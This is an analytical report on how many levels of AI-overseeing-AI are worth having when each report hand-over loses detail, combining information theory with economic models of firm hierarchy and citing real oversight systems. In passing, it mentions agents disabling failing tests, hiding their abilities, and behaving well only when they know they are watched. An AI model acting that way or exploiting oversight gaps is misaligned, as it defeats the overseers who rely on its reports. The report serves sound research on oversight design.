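# How many levels of AI oversight are worth having when each hand-over loses information

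## The question, and how loss and gain are counted

In layered AI oversight, AI systems judge the work of other AI systems, further AI systems judge those judgements, and a person receives the last report. Companies adopt it because AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on their own, produce more work than people can read. Each added layer should bring some gain, such as a second look or a shorter report, but it also adds a hand-over between the work and the person responsible for it, and hand-overs lose detail. The question is whether there is a best finite number of layers and, if so, what it depends on.

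Imagine a company with a thousand AI agents working on its software. Each agent leaves a transcript, a record of its actions and written reasoning. An AI overseer reads each transcript, decides whether the agent did anything improper, and writes half a page. Twenty more AI overseers each read fifty of those half-pages and write a page of their own, and a manager reads the twenty pages. Suppose one of the agents switched off a failing test to finish on time. The manager learns of it only if the overseer who read that transcript noticed it and wrote it down, and the next overseer included it in their page.

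A level is one rank of overseers, and n is the number of levels. The manager counts as a level but the agents under judgement do not, so the example has three. A link is one hand-over of a message between adjacent levels. A plain chain of n levels has n − 1 links, so the manager in the example is two links away from the overseer who opened the transcript. With n = 1 there are no links, because the manager reads the transcripts directly. The manager can still misread them, but that is an error of judgement rather than a loss from a hand-over. The span, b, is the number of subordinates who report to one overseer (fifty in the middle of the example, twenty at the top). The best depth is the number of levels at which adding another stops improving the result.

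### Where layered oversight comes from

The idea began as a way to train AI systems on tasks that no person could grade alone. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called their version iterated amplification. A human expert splits a hard question into subquestions, gives those to several copies of the current model, and combines the answers. Together they do somewhat better than one copy alone, so the developers train the model to predict the team's answers. Copies of the improved model then replace the old ones, and the cycle repeats. If a document is too long for one person, the expert can look at small parts of it and leave the rest to the copies.

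The experiments used five toy computational tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a short program standing in for the human. Models trained with the method learned the tasks almost as fast as models given ordinary training on the correct answers. According to an appendix, the team was slightly less accurate on questions at a given depth than the single model was on questions one step shallower, because the team needed several of the model's answers to be right at once.

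A month later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling. A reward model learns to predict a user's approval and scores an agent during training. The user trains the first agent with unaided feedback, and each agent then helps the user evaluate the next, more capable one. To train an agent that writes novels, for instance, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the development of the characters. The paper compares the scheme to a company in which every manager, up to the chief executive, evaluates only the people directly below them. Unlike a person who reads only the final report, however, the user in this scheme trains the agents at every level.

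Leike and colleagues left open a question close to the one here, which is whether a narrower agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next agent or whether training can dampen them. They argued that if the accumulation of mistakes can be bounded, one could show step by step, as in a proof by induction, that the whole hierarchy is aligned. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* later described the general pattern as recursive oversight, in which assistants trained on an imperfect signal R are used to build a better signal R′, and the process is repeated to get R″ and so on. This definition does not guarantee that R′ is better than R.

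By 2026, the pressure to add layers of oversight came largely from the volume of work agents were doing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and employees began building tools to monitor the agents instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in a long chain, and includes AI-assisted oversight among the alternatives. Where agents delegate to sub-agents, it asks whoever runs the coordinating software to keep oversight coherent across the chain. There is little evidence about which method to use. A survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), considers it too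 early to rank recursive reward modelling against its main rivals for agents in real use.

The first of two working examples is the system Anthropic built to monitor its computer-use feature, which launched in October 2024 and lets a model operate a computer for a user. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how it works. A model first summarizes each interaction, reducing what can be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) to a few hundred. In a second pass, a model reads those summaries, usually all of a single user's, and reports on the overall pattern. A human reviewer then reads the reports that the system flags. The system therefore has three levels and two links, but the reviewer can bypass both links by opening the particular interactions that the reports cite.

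The other case comes from *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), which describes how METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated a hack involving a swarm of AI agents. The swarm left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and METR's small team had AI agents do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly 400,000 dollars. METR warned in its report, among other things, that the model GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, so the problem arose in the reading itself, before the first link.

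### Why a relay cannot help

A relay is an overseer who passes on a message without adding evidence about the matter judged. Information theory sets a firm limit on what relays can do. Let X be the fact of interest (did the agent cheat?), Y the first overseer's report, and Z what the next overseer writes after reading Y and nothing else. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how much Y reduces the uncertainty about X. If X is a yes-or-no matter that could as easily go either way, the measure runs from 0, when Y is no help, to 1, when Y settles the matter. The data processing inequality then states:

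$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y) \quad \text{whenever } X \to Y \to Z$$

The arrows mean that Z depends on X only through Y, so a stage that receives only the previous message cannot add information about the original.

The reason is that when two different messages turn into the same message, no later reader can tell which one it was. The second overseer may well write a longer and more confident page than the one it read. But as *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains, any new information a channel creates is unrelated to anything earlier in the chain. This limit can be useful. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a version of the inequality to bound how much of earlier agents' private information the last agent in a sequence can leak.

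*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the inequality to language models that work in rounds, each seeing only the previous round's output. It adds that information strictly falls whenever a round merges different messages into one, as voting and summarising do. This claim is slightly too strong, because a summary that merges only messages with the same bearing on X loses nothing about X. A good summariser aims for this, which is the best a relay can do.

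The inequality limits what a message contains, but a real reader may extract much less than that. According to *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), messages between agents can never hold more information than the original material, but agents using them can still outperform a single reader who uses long material badly. *PACE* (2026) states that the bound matters in practice only when the total reasoning budget stays fixed and the single reader does not get worse as the material grows. A manager with an hour to read a thousand transcripts falls far short of the second condition, so twenty pages may be more useful to that manager than the full transcripts, even though they contain less information.

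Now put numbers on the loss. Suppose the first overseer reaches the right yes-or-no verdict, and each link then flips the verdict with probability 0.05, whatever the truth is and whatever the other links do. After two links the verdict is right if neither link flipped it or if both did, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. For longer chains, count a right verdict as +1 and a wrong one as −1. Each link multiplies the average score by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so after L links

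$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1 + 0.9^L}{2}$$

This gives 95% after one link, about 80% after five and 67% after ten. A coin toss would give 50%. The fall is steeper when measured in bits. For an evenly balanced question, the verdict carries 0.71 bits after one link, 0.27 after five and 0.09 after ten.

The fidelity per link, f, is the share of the signal that survives one hand-over. In this chain the signal is the verdict's advantage over a coin toss, so f is 0.9. The loss per link, 1 − f, is 0.1, which is twice the probability that a link flips the verdict. If the first overseer is right with probability p, the accuracy at the top after L links is ½ + (p − ½) × 0.9^L. For example, if the first overseer is right 90% of the time, the verdict at the top after five links is right about 74% of the time.

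More careful relays only slow the decline in accuracy. With a flip probability of 0.01 at each link, accuracy is about 91% after ten links, compared with 99% after one. The best depth for a chain of pure relays is therefore one level. More levels can be better only if they add something beyond passing information on.

### What a level might add

Adding levels lets an overseer cover more material. An overseer who can read 20 items a week covers 20 transcripts alone, 400 through one level of subordinates with the same capacity, and 8,000 through two. The work also finishes sooner when subordinates read at the same time, which is the gain in the economist Roy Radner's model of hierarchy. Reading summaries of many transcripts can also reveal patterns that no single transcript shows. Sumers and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a model to click a button on a website, which could be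 a routine test of the site or one click among thousands in a fraud against advertisers. An overseer can't tell which from one transcript, but can see the pattern by reading hundreds of summaries together. The data processing inequality doesn't prevent this, because each summary adds information about a different original.

The most direct way around the inequality is to gather fresh evidence. An overseer might rerun the agent's code, open the transcript, or question the agent. In *The Reasoning Trap*, the exact condition for a round to add information is that it brings in material drawn directly from the original that contains something the previous message did not. Some layered schemes build this in. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into at least three layers: staff who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look for drift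 over many cases, and compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. The upper layers often work from data aggregated over days or weeks, but every layer monitors the task itself, so none has to be a relay.

A level can also check and correct the one below. If a report describes a disabled test but concludes "no problems found", an overseer can reverse the conclusion without new evidence. The inequality still holds, because the information was already in the report and the first overseer used it poorly. Whether a second reader does any better is an empirical question, and the evidence from human readers is discouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from a GPT-4 model that they knew was usually but not always right. In one study, participants who checked the answers through online research became more confident in them, even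 when the answers were wrong. In another, seeing arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy in cases where the model had erred, but neither study found an overall advantage for the methods it tested. A checker who defers to the model in this way misleads the next level by passing on the same error with more confidence. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that AI overseers can have a similar weakness.

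The remaining gain is a smaller gap in capability between overseer and overseen. A weak overseer may have little chance of judging a much stronger system but a fair chance of judging a slightly stronger one. Intermediate levels would split one large gap into several small ones. This is the idea behind what *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls nested scalable oversight.

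### Three measures of loss

Research on hierarchies and chains measures loss in at least three ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. The first is the probability that a fact survives. If each link passes a fact on with probability s and otherwise drops it, the fact gets through L links with probability s^L. The second is the probability that a verdict is flipped, as in the chain above. The third is added variance, which suits numbers better than verdicts. If overseers pass on a risk score and each link adds independent random error with variance v, L links add a variance of Lv.

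The table uses a loss of "5% per link" for every measure. For added variance, this means each link adds error whose variance is 5% of the variance of the true scores. The last row shows the share of variance in the final score that still comes from the true score.

| After this many links | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the fact has survived | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
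| Chance that the verdict is right | 95% | 80% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Share of variance from the true score | 95% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 29% |

The last two rows look identical up to ten links, so they are most likely to be confused there. After twenty links the verdict is right 56% of the time, which makes it close to useless. If half of a score's variance comes from the truth, the score still has a correlation of about 0.71 with the truth, which is good enough to decide which cases to look at first. The 36% in the top row is the chance that a fact arrives at all. That is poor if the fact was a warning the manager needed, but a warning that does arrive is intact.

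Converting one measure into another requires an assumption about what the receiver does. If a link loses the verdict 10% of the time and the receiver replaces it with a coin toss, the verdict flips 5% of the time, as in the chain above. If the receiver notices the verdict is missing and asks again, the loss may be close to zero.

A single flip probability can combine two different error rates, because overseers miss misconduct and raise false alarms at different rates. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that human reviewers had labelled. With false alarms held at 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the cheating on tasks but only about 80% of the cases in which an agent hid its abilities. These are errors in reading a transcript, so they belong to the first level rather than to a link between levels. If a link made errors at the same rates, turning 5% of clean verdicts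 into alarms and 20% of alarms into clean verdicts, its fidelity would be 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75. A long chain of such links would end up raising an alarm in one case out of five, whatever the agents had done.

Published percentages need the same care. Sumers and colleagues report that when Anthropic staff compared first-pass summaries of computer use with the originals, they found 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The 96% should not be used as f, because it reflects only whether a summary contained invented material. Omissions are counted under the 98%, and both figures include summaries with minor faults. Neither figure applies to the second pass, whose summaries are harder to grade; the team reports only that they were highly reliable in practice. A summary may also fail the test and still lead the next reader to the right verdict, or pass it despite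 lacking the line about agent 613.

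## Williamson's firm: control lost at every level

One manager can supervise only so many people, so a firm has to add ranks of managers to grow. Instructions and reports then pass through more people. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, worked out how large a firm should grow when its owner loses some control at every rank.

Williamson took the evidence for this loss from psychology. Frederic Bartlett had asked people to repeat a story or copy a drawing one after another, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few repetitions, and after eighteen copies a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat. The participants often believed they had left out nothing important. Williamson added that a fully occupied executive can follow a new part of the firm only by giving up some detail about the old parts.

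### The formula

Williamson's firm is a pyramid in which everyone above the bottom level supervises b people. The owner is level 1 and the production workers are level n, so the firm has b^(n−1) workers. The workers' counterparts in AI oversight are the overseers who read the transcripts, so n is the number of levels in both cases.

Here, the fidelity per link, f, is the share of a subordinate's work that serves the superior's aims. It falls when orders arrive garbled or when garbled reports lead a superior to give poor orders. Williamson assumed that these losses multiply down the hierarchy and that no level repairs another's losses, so a share f^(n−1) of each worker's effort serves the owner. If one worker's full effort makes one unit of output, the firm makes (fb)^(n−1) units.

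Workers earn a wage w, and each rank earns β times as much as the rank below. The firm sells each unit at a price P and spends r on materials and other non-wage costs, which leaves a net price of P − r. Its profit is

$$\Pi(n) = (P-r)(fb)^{n-1} - w\sum_{i=1}^{n} b^{\,i-1}\beta^{\,n-i}$$

For example, with b = 8, β = 1.5 and three levels, the firm pays 64 workers w each, eight managers 1.5w each and the owner 2.25w, for a total wage bill of 78.25w.

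The sum is a geometric series equal to (bⁿ − βⁿ)/(b − β). When b is well above β, the βⁿ soon stops mattering (at five levels it is about 8, against 32,768 for bⁿ), so drop it:

$$\Pi(n) \approx (P-r)(fb)^{n-1} - \frac{w\,b^{\,n}}{b-\beta}$$

Now treat n as if it could take any value, and find where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$(P-r)(fb)^{n-1}\ln(fb) = \frac{w\,b^{\,n}\ln b}{b-\beta}$$

Dividing both sides by b^(n−1) leaves n only in the exponent of f:

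$$f^{\,n-1} = \frac{w}{P-r}\cdot\frac{b}{b-\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln b}{\ln (fb)}$$

Taking logarithms then gives the best depth:

$$n^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln f}\left[\ln\frac{w}{P-r} + \ln\frac{b}{b-\beta} + \ln\frac{\ln b}{\ln(fb)}\right]$$

Mookherjee's (2009) survey, *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the same formula, with P as the price minus material costs. It requires f below 1, b above β and fb above 1. The last condition means a manager's subordinates must together deliver more than one worker would alone.

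The figures in the table are this report's calculations from the formula, for an example firm with a span of 8, a wage step of 1.5 and a base wage equal to half the net price.

| Fidelity per link, f | Best depth, n* | Share of effort surviving at that depth | Workers at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.7 | 69% | about 30 |
| 0.90 | 5.1 | 65% | about 5,200 |
| 0.95 | 10.0 | 63% | about 130 million |
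| 0.99 | 48.8 | 62% | about 10⁴³ |

A real firm must have a whole number of levels, and one too many can turn a profit into a large loss. With f = 0.9 and a net price of 1, the exact profit expression gives a profit of 59 with four levels, a profit of 167 with five and a loss of 815 with six. The changes are large because each new level multiplies the workforce by eight.

A firm with f = 0.99 would run out of customers and people long before loss of control limited its size, so the last row is not a forecast. Williamson also applied the model to data on 500 of the largest American firms and estimated that the best depth was four to seven levels. With the costs in the example, that range corresponds to an f between about 0.87 and 0.93.

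### Why small changes in f matter so much

Managers raise the wage bill per worker from w to about w × b/(b − β), which in the example is a rise from 0.50 to 0.62 of the net price. The firm therefore breaks even when 62% of each worker's effort still serves the owner and about 38% is lost. It takes fewer than five links to lose that much at 10% per link, and 48 links at 1%. The best depth is slightly less than this break-even depth.

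For small losses, the formula in this example is approximately n* = 1 + 0.49/(1 − f), so halving the loss per link roughly doubles the number of links. Raising f from 0.80 to 0.81 adds 0.13 levels, while raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 adds more than five.

This makes the formula hard to use for planning, because nobody knows f that precisely. Suppose a team tests a link on 100 messages and three are lost. The 95% confidence interval for the true loss runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%, and the corresponding best depth falls from 79 levels to 6. Estimating f for language models requires experiments in which models relay messages, and distinguishing 0.98 from 0.99 with much confidence would take thousands of trials for each kind of task.

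The best depth also depends on the span and the wage. At f = 0.9, halving the span to 4 reduces the best depth from 5.1 levels to 2.4, and doubling it to 16 raises the best depth to 6.3. With the span kept at 8, cutting the base wage from half the net price to a twentieth raises the best depth to 27. Without wages there is no best depth, since total output grows with every added level as long as fb exceeds 1. Lost control limits Williamson's firm only because the wage bill grows in proportion to the workforce while useful output grows more slowly. Models of trees of noisy judges include no wages, so any limit on their depth must have another cause.

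### Whether lost control has to limit a firm

Williamson assumed a value for f without explaining it. Later economists tried to derive the loss from how supervised people behave, and several of their models had no limit on firm size.

Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, model a firm whose employees choose how much of the week to work. Supervisors divide their time equally among their subordinates and sometimes check how much one of them has worked. A subordinate caught slacking loses pay for the missing hours, but one who isn't checked gets full pay. Supervisors' own superiors check and pay them in the same way, and supervisors report honestly.

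An invented example shows why such a firm can keep growing. Suppose full-time production work brings in 100 a week. An owner who supervises all week can keep ten workers busy 80% of the time, at an expected wage of 60 each, and makes 10 × (80 − 60) = 200. If one of those workers becomes a supervisor and supervises for 80% of the week, the firm can add eight new workers who are also busy 80% of the time. It loses 80 in production and gains 8 × 20 = 160, a net gain of 80. It can repeat this step at each new level. The only requirement is that the owner earns more by supervising one level of workers than by doing production work alone (here, 200 against 100).

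Supervisors slack in this firm too, but the losses don't accumulate. A supervisor's slacking affects only the people directly below, and the firm makes up for it by giving each supervisor eight people to oversee instead of ten.

Calvo and Wellisz found that the limit can return if employees know when someone is watching, because they work only during those hours. Keeping 100 workers busy for half the week takes a combined 50 weeks of supervision. Keeping their supervisors busy for those 50 weeks takes another 50 weeks from the people above them, and so on up to the owner, who has only one week to give. Random checks remove the limit because one supervisor can then keep several people working at once.

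Qian's *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy* (1994) combined this model with Williamson's. The firm chooses effort, wages, spans and the number of levels together, and its revenue depends on the product of everyone's effort in the chain. Qian found that effort and pay fall from the top of the hierarchy to the bottom. As the firm expands, top managers put in more effort and workers put in less.

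Economists disagree about whether Qian's firm has a maximum size. Mookherjee argues that it does when full effort is impossibly costly. Everyone's effort then stays some distance below 100%, so the product of effort across levels shrinks towards zero as levels are added. Goubko and Mishin, in *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms*, read Qian as proving that profit keeps rising with size. Either outcome is mathematically possible, depending on how close the top managers come to full effort. If every link loses 10%, almost nothing survives a long enough chain. If the first link loses 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, about 81% survives however long the chain becomes, which is more than the 62% that the firm in the example needs. Similarly, the firm in Goubko and Mishin's own model has a maximum size if the loss of control grows towards the top of the hierarchy, and otherwise may have none.

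Mookherjee's more basic objection to Qian's model is that supervisors are there to make other people work, so it is unclear why their own effort should enter revenue a second time. If the limit comes from counting that effort twice, Qian has assumed the cumulative loss, much as Williamson did.

Goubko and Mishin also group Qian with Martin Beckmann, who argued in 1960 that administrative costs cannot limit a firm because they grow roughly in proportion to its size. But Beckmann counted only managers' wages, which corresponds to f = 1 in Williamson's formula. Profit also grows in proportion to size in that case, so Beckmann's result doesn't contradict Williamson.

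Dishonest reports could bring back the limit on a firm's size. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes the supervisor to hide evidence from the owner. In an example by Datta, owners detect such deals when audits at successive levels give different results, which becomes less likely as the firm grows, so collusion limits its size. Tsumagari found no such limit when supervisors have overlapping areas and check one another's reports, because the firm can widen its existing levels instead of adding new ones. McAfee and McMillan (1990), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, found a limit without bribes. In their model, managers profit from knowing more than the owner about what the firm can do. The owner's attempts to recover some of that profit distort the firm's decisions, and the inefficiency varies with the length of the hierarchy.

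All these models leave out time. A 2015 extension of Williamson's model follows one superior and one honest subordinate over many rounds. A superior with a slightly wrong picture asks slightly wrong questions, and the answers make the picture worse. In eight of ten simulated runs, control collapsed within 100 rounds, suddenly and at unpredictable moments. The collapse appeared only after the modellers made garbled messages reduce the quality of answers more than proportionally. When the reduction was proportional, control fluctuated but did not collapse. The simulation therefore shows that control can fail after a period of stable f, but it does not establish how likely that failure is.

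### A test on American manufacturers

Canbäck (2003), in *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, tested a later and broader version of Williamson's theory using 1998 data on 784 US manufacturing firms with sales above 500 million dollars. The theory lists four sources of inefficiency in large firms. One of them, distorted communication, corresponds to the loss of control in the 1967 model, and Canbäck used the number of levels in a firm as a proxy for it.

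In the main statistical model, firms with more levels had slightly lower profitability (a standardized coefficient of −0.16) and slightly higher growth (+0.09), but chance could explain both. Canbäck tested the hypothesis that distorted communication harms performance and reports a p-value of 21%, so chance alone would produce an effect this strong about one time in five. He called this result inconclusive, while the tests supported the other three sources of inefficiency to varying degrees. The clearest effect was slower growth in firms whose senior managers were out of touch, judged by the firm's age and its leaders' tenure.

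The test is a weak check on the formula because it doesn't measure f, so it can't distinguish a firm with seven careful levels from one with seven careless levels. Canbäck had the number of levels for only 386 of the firms, and all the data come from one sector in one year. Also, if firms choose roughly the right number of levels for their own circumstances, each one is near the top of its own profit curve, where the curve is flat. Comparing such firms would show little connection between levels and profit even if the sample were larger and Williamson's formula were exactly right.

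Canbäck also observes that no American business at the time had more than ten levels or a million employees. This suggests that something limits the size of firms, though it could be the size of their markets. Historical evidence fits the formula's prediction that better communication leads to deeper hierarchies. Meagher's *Generalizing incentives and loss of control in an optimal hierarchy* derives the related prediction that better information technology produces larger hierarchies, and finds support for it in published histories of the modern corporation.

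### Overseers in place of workers

The formula applies to AI oversight if the overseers who read transcripts take the place of the production workers. If each reads b transcripts, n levels cover bⁿ transcripts. The fidelity f becomes the share of findings that survive one hand-over upwards. The ratio w/(P − r) becomes the cost of having a transcript read divided by the value of overseeing it, and β becomes the cost of an overseer relative to one a level below. With these substitutions, the best depths in the table stay the same.

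If the same model does the work at every level, β is close to 1, and the best depth at f = 0.9 rises from 5.1 to 5.8. If each level uses a model that costs three times as much as the one below, the best depth falls to 2.6. A highly paid person at the top hardly changes the best depth, because the firm pays that one salary however many levels lie beneath.

The cost of reading matters far more. METR's investigation of the agent swarm cost roughly 300 dollars per transcript. If overseeing a transcript were worth ten times the cost of reading it, the formula would give a best depth of about 20 levels at f = 0.9, enough to cover more than a billion billion transcripts. METR had about 1,300, which four levels with a span of eight would cover. Williamson's firm can always sell more output, but overseers have a limited number of transcripts to read. Once those are covered, another level adds a hand-over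 without extending coverage.

With a fixed number of transcripts, T, the remaining choice is between a few levels with wide spans and many levels with narrow ones. In an extended version of the model, Williamson let control fall as the span widens, with f = exp(−kb²), where k sets how quickly attention runs out. Larger firms then have more levels and narrower spans, but Mookherjee warns that this result seems to depend on the particular function. The same is true of oversight. If a wide span harms the first reading as much as it harms the later links, the share of information that survives is

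$$f^{\,n} = \exp\!\left(-k\,b^2\,\frac{\ln T}{\ln b}\right)$$

The best whole-number span is 2. If f falls as exp(−kb) instead, the best span is 3, and if the span has no effect on f, one overseer should read everything. Wider spans cost less, since a span of 2 needs almost as many overseers as there are transcripts. A developer would have to measure how f changes with the span before choosing between these designs.

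The models based on effort are harder to apply to AI oversight. Calvo and Wellisz's employees work because they lose pay if they are caught slacking. An AI overseer who misreads a report isn't slacking, so the threat of a check does nothing to improve f. Checks might still influence the agents being judged, if training has taught them to avoid getting caught. Then, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model, it matters whether they know when they are being watched. An agent who can tell which transcripts the overseers will read can behave well only in those.

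The most serious mismatch is in what counts as a good result. At the best depth, Williamson's firm loses between 31% and 38% of its workers' effort in every row of the table and still maximizes its profit, because one worker's output makes up for another's lost output. A thousand accurate reports about harmless agents do not make up for one lost warning about a dangerous one. Suppose a manager requires each warning the first overseer writes down to have at least a 95% chance of reaching the top. With f = 0.99, this allows five links, and so six levels instead of 49. With f = 0.95 it allows two levels, and with f = 0.9 the manager has to read the transcripts directly.

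## Radner's hierarchy, with errors in judgement and in hand-over

Williamson's firm adds levels so that it can grow. An organisation with a fixed amount of work, such as a batch of transcripts, may add them to finish sooner. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, worked out how such an organisation can finish in the least time.

Radner's 1993 model has no noise, unlike the team theory he had earlier helped to develop, which studies people who share a goal but receive different, noisy signals. Managers in the model work at limited speed but never misjudge an item or garble a message, and the only measures of a hierarchy are how many managers it needs and how long it takes to reach a decision. An extra level can add delay and wages but cannot reduce accuracy. To find how noise affects the best number of levels, one has to add it to the model, either in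 the managers' judgements or in the hand-overs between them, and the two choices give different answers.

### The fastest hierarchy

Suppose a company wants to find the most serious case of misconduct in a batch of 64 transcripts. Reading a transcript and comparing it with the most serious one so far takes one round, so one manager working alone needs 64 rounds. (Every overseer counts as a manager in this model, whatever their rank.)

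Radner's fastest hierarchy is the reduced tree. Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, set out its construction step by step. With eight managers it works like this:

1. Each manager reads eight transcripts and keeps the most serious. This takes eight rounds.
2. Manager 2 passes a transcript to manager 1, 4 to 3, 6 to 5 and 8 to 7. Each receiver compares it with their own and keeps the more serious one.
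3. Manager 3 passes a transcript to 1, and 7 to 5.
4. Manager 5 passes a transcript to 1, who makes the last comparison.

The whole job takes 8 + 3 = 11 rounds. For N items and P managers, where P is a power of two that divides N, the delay is

$$\frac{N}{P} + \log_2 P$$

The tree has log₂ P + 1 levels, or four in the example. Managers 2, 4, 6 and 8 are at the bottom, 3 and 7 are above them, 5 is on the next level, and 1 is at the top. Manager 1 has one direct subordinate at every lower level, so manager 2 reports straight to manager 1, skipping two ranks. Garicano and Prat (2011) explain the odd shape in *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*. The upper ranks of the reduced tree read transcripts too and take in reports as these become ready, whereas in a conventional hierarchy they wait while the bottom rank reads. A conventional hierarchy of seven managers, in which everyone above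 the bottom has two subordinates, would need 20 rounds for the same 64 transcripts.

Doubling the number of managers halves the time for the first reading and adds one round at the end. A second manager cuts the delay from 64 rounds to 33, but going from 16 managers to 32 saves only one round, and going from 32 to 64 saves nothing. The delay cannot fall below 1 + log₂ N rounds, which is seven here, however many managers there are.

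The model covers tasks in which the grouping of items doesn't affect the result, such as adding numbers or finding the largest. A superior can then treat a subordinate's result like a raw item. To find the most serious of 64 transcripts, for example, a superior needs only the most serious one from each group of eight, so a perfect hand-over of that transcript loses nothing relevant. Spotting click fraud is different, because it depends on a pattern across transcripts, and a manager who passes up only one loses the pattern.

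Radner's construction also assumes that each batch is finished before the next arrives. For a steady stream of work, Garicano and Prat point to a model by Patrick Bolton and Mathias Dewatripont that favours a more conventional shape. If each batch has four items, two managers in a reduced tree finish it in three rounds, but the top manager is busy for all three, so a new batch can start only every three rounds. With two managers at the bottom and a third who only compares their results, a batch takes four rounds, but a new one can start every two. A company whose agents work around the clock may care more about keeping up with the work than about finishing any one batch quickly.

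Few firms seem to use the reduced tree. Radner noted that AT&T called reporting past a rank "skip-level reporting", but he did not think the practice was widespread.

### Delay in a changing environment

Delay alone does no harm if the transcripts describe finished work and nobody is waiting. But if the situation changes while reports move up the hierarchy, delay has much the same effect as the garbled messages in Williamson's firm.

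*Structure and Returns to Scale of Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* (Van Zandt, 2002) models an organisation that keeps dividing a resource among units whose needs change. Information about those needs goes up the hierarchy and budgets come down. Let ρ, between 0 and 1, be the share of its value that information keeps over one period. An office that acts on information L periods old gets ρ^L of the benefit that current information would give it. A level that adds d periods of delay multiplies the value of the information by ρ^d, so ρ^d corresponds to f.

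The top office has the oldest information. In an organisation with M units, combining the reports takes at least ln M periods, even when many people share the work. With a span of b, the office produces a benefit of σ²(b − 1)ρ^L, where σ² measures how much the units' needs vary, and costs wb in wages. It can pay for itself only if ρ^(ln M) is greater than w/σ², and so only if

$$M < \left(\frac{w}{\sigma^2}\right)^{1/\ln \rho}$$

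With w/σ² = 0.5, this ceiling is about 740,000 units when information keeps 95% of its value over a period, 720 units when it keeps 90%, and 22 when it keeps 80%. The formula leaves out some of the delay, so the true limit is lower.

Wages are essential to this result, as they were to Williamson's. Van Zandt finds no limit to the hierarchy's size if managers cost nothing and it may have any number of levels, because two identical organisations can always join under a new head office. The offices below it carry on with the same information as before, and even a head office with badly outdated information adds a little by moving resources between them. When managers are paid, delay does limit the hierarchy, because at some size the head office's stale decisions are no longer worth its salaries.

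Van Zandt also found that faster managers lead to larger hierarchies and faster change leads to smaller ones, and remarked that information technology tends to speed up both. The same applies to AI. Overseers read quickly, but the agents they watch also act quickly, so the right size for the hierarchy depends on how much the agents do while a report is on its way up.

The absence of a limit with free managers depends on the lower offices being able to act on their own. It disappears when a decision has to wait for the whole hierarchy. Meagher, Orbay and Van Zandt (2001), in *Hierarchy Size and Environmental Uncertainty*, study a firm that estimates one changing quantity from noisy observations. If it takes a new sample of K observations every period, the expected squared error of its estimate is

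$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{K} + d\,\sigma_v^2$$

where σ_ε² is the error variance of one observation, σ_v² is the variance that the quantity picks up each period, and d is the delay. A larger sample gives a better picture of an older state of affairs.

To turn this into a number of levels, suppose that a reduced tree averages the observations as fast as possible, so that d = 1 + log₂ K. If σ_ε² is 100 times σ_v², the expected error (in units of σ_v²) is 9.1 with 32 observations, 8.6 with 64 and 8.8 with 128, so the best choice is 64, which takes six levels. If σ_v² is ten times larger, the best choice is eight observations and three levels. These figures were calculated for this report, but they agree with what Meagher and colleagues found more generally. As the environment becomes more stable, the best staff size grows if managers are free, but eventually shrinks again if they are paid,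 because a few observations are enough to track something that hardly changes.

In some environments, one level is best even when managers cost nothing. Van Zandt and Radner (1996) give an example in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* where a fresh observation is always worth more than a subordinate's report. They compare this to a manager who would rather read today's newspaper than listen to a summary of the last five days' news. Reading a report takes time that the manager could have spent on something current. This trade-off doesn't arise in Radner's original model, where all items are equally old.

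### Errors in comparison

Schulte and Grüner kept Radner's timing but let managers make mistakes. A manager comparing two items keeps the better one with probability c, which is above ½. Errors are independent, and c is the same however different the items are. Managers pick one winner from a fixed set, whereas in Sah and Stiglitz's better-known model of fallible managers they accept or reject projects one at a time. The question is how often the best item wins. In the oversight example, the "best" item is the most serious case of misconduct.

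Each manager starts with m = N/P items in random order. If the best item is first or second in the pile, it has to win m − 1 comparisons to survive. If it is third it has to win m − 2, and if it is last it has to win only one. Averaging over all positions, the probability that it survives the first reading is

$$g(m) = \frac{c + c^2 + \dots + c^{\,m-1} + c^{\,m-1}}{m}, \qquad g(1)=1$$

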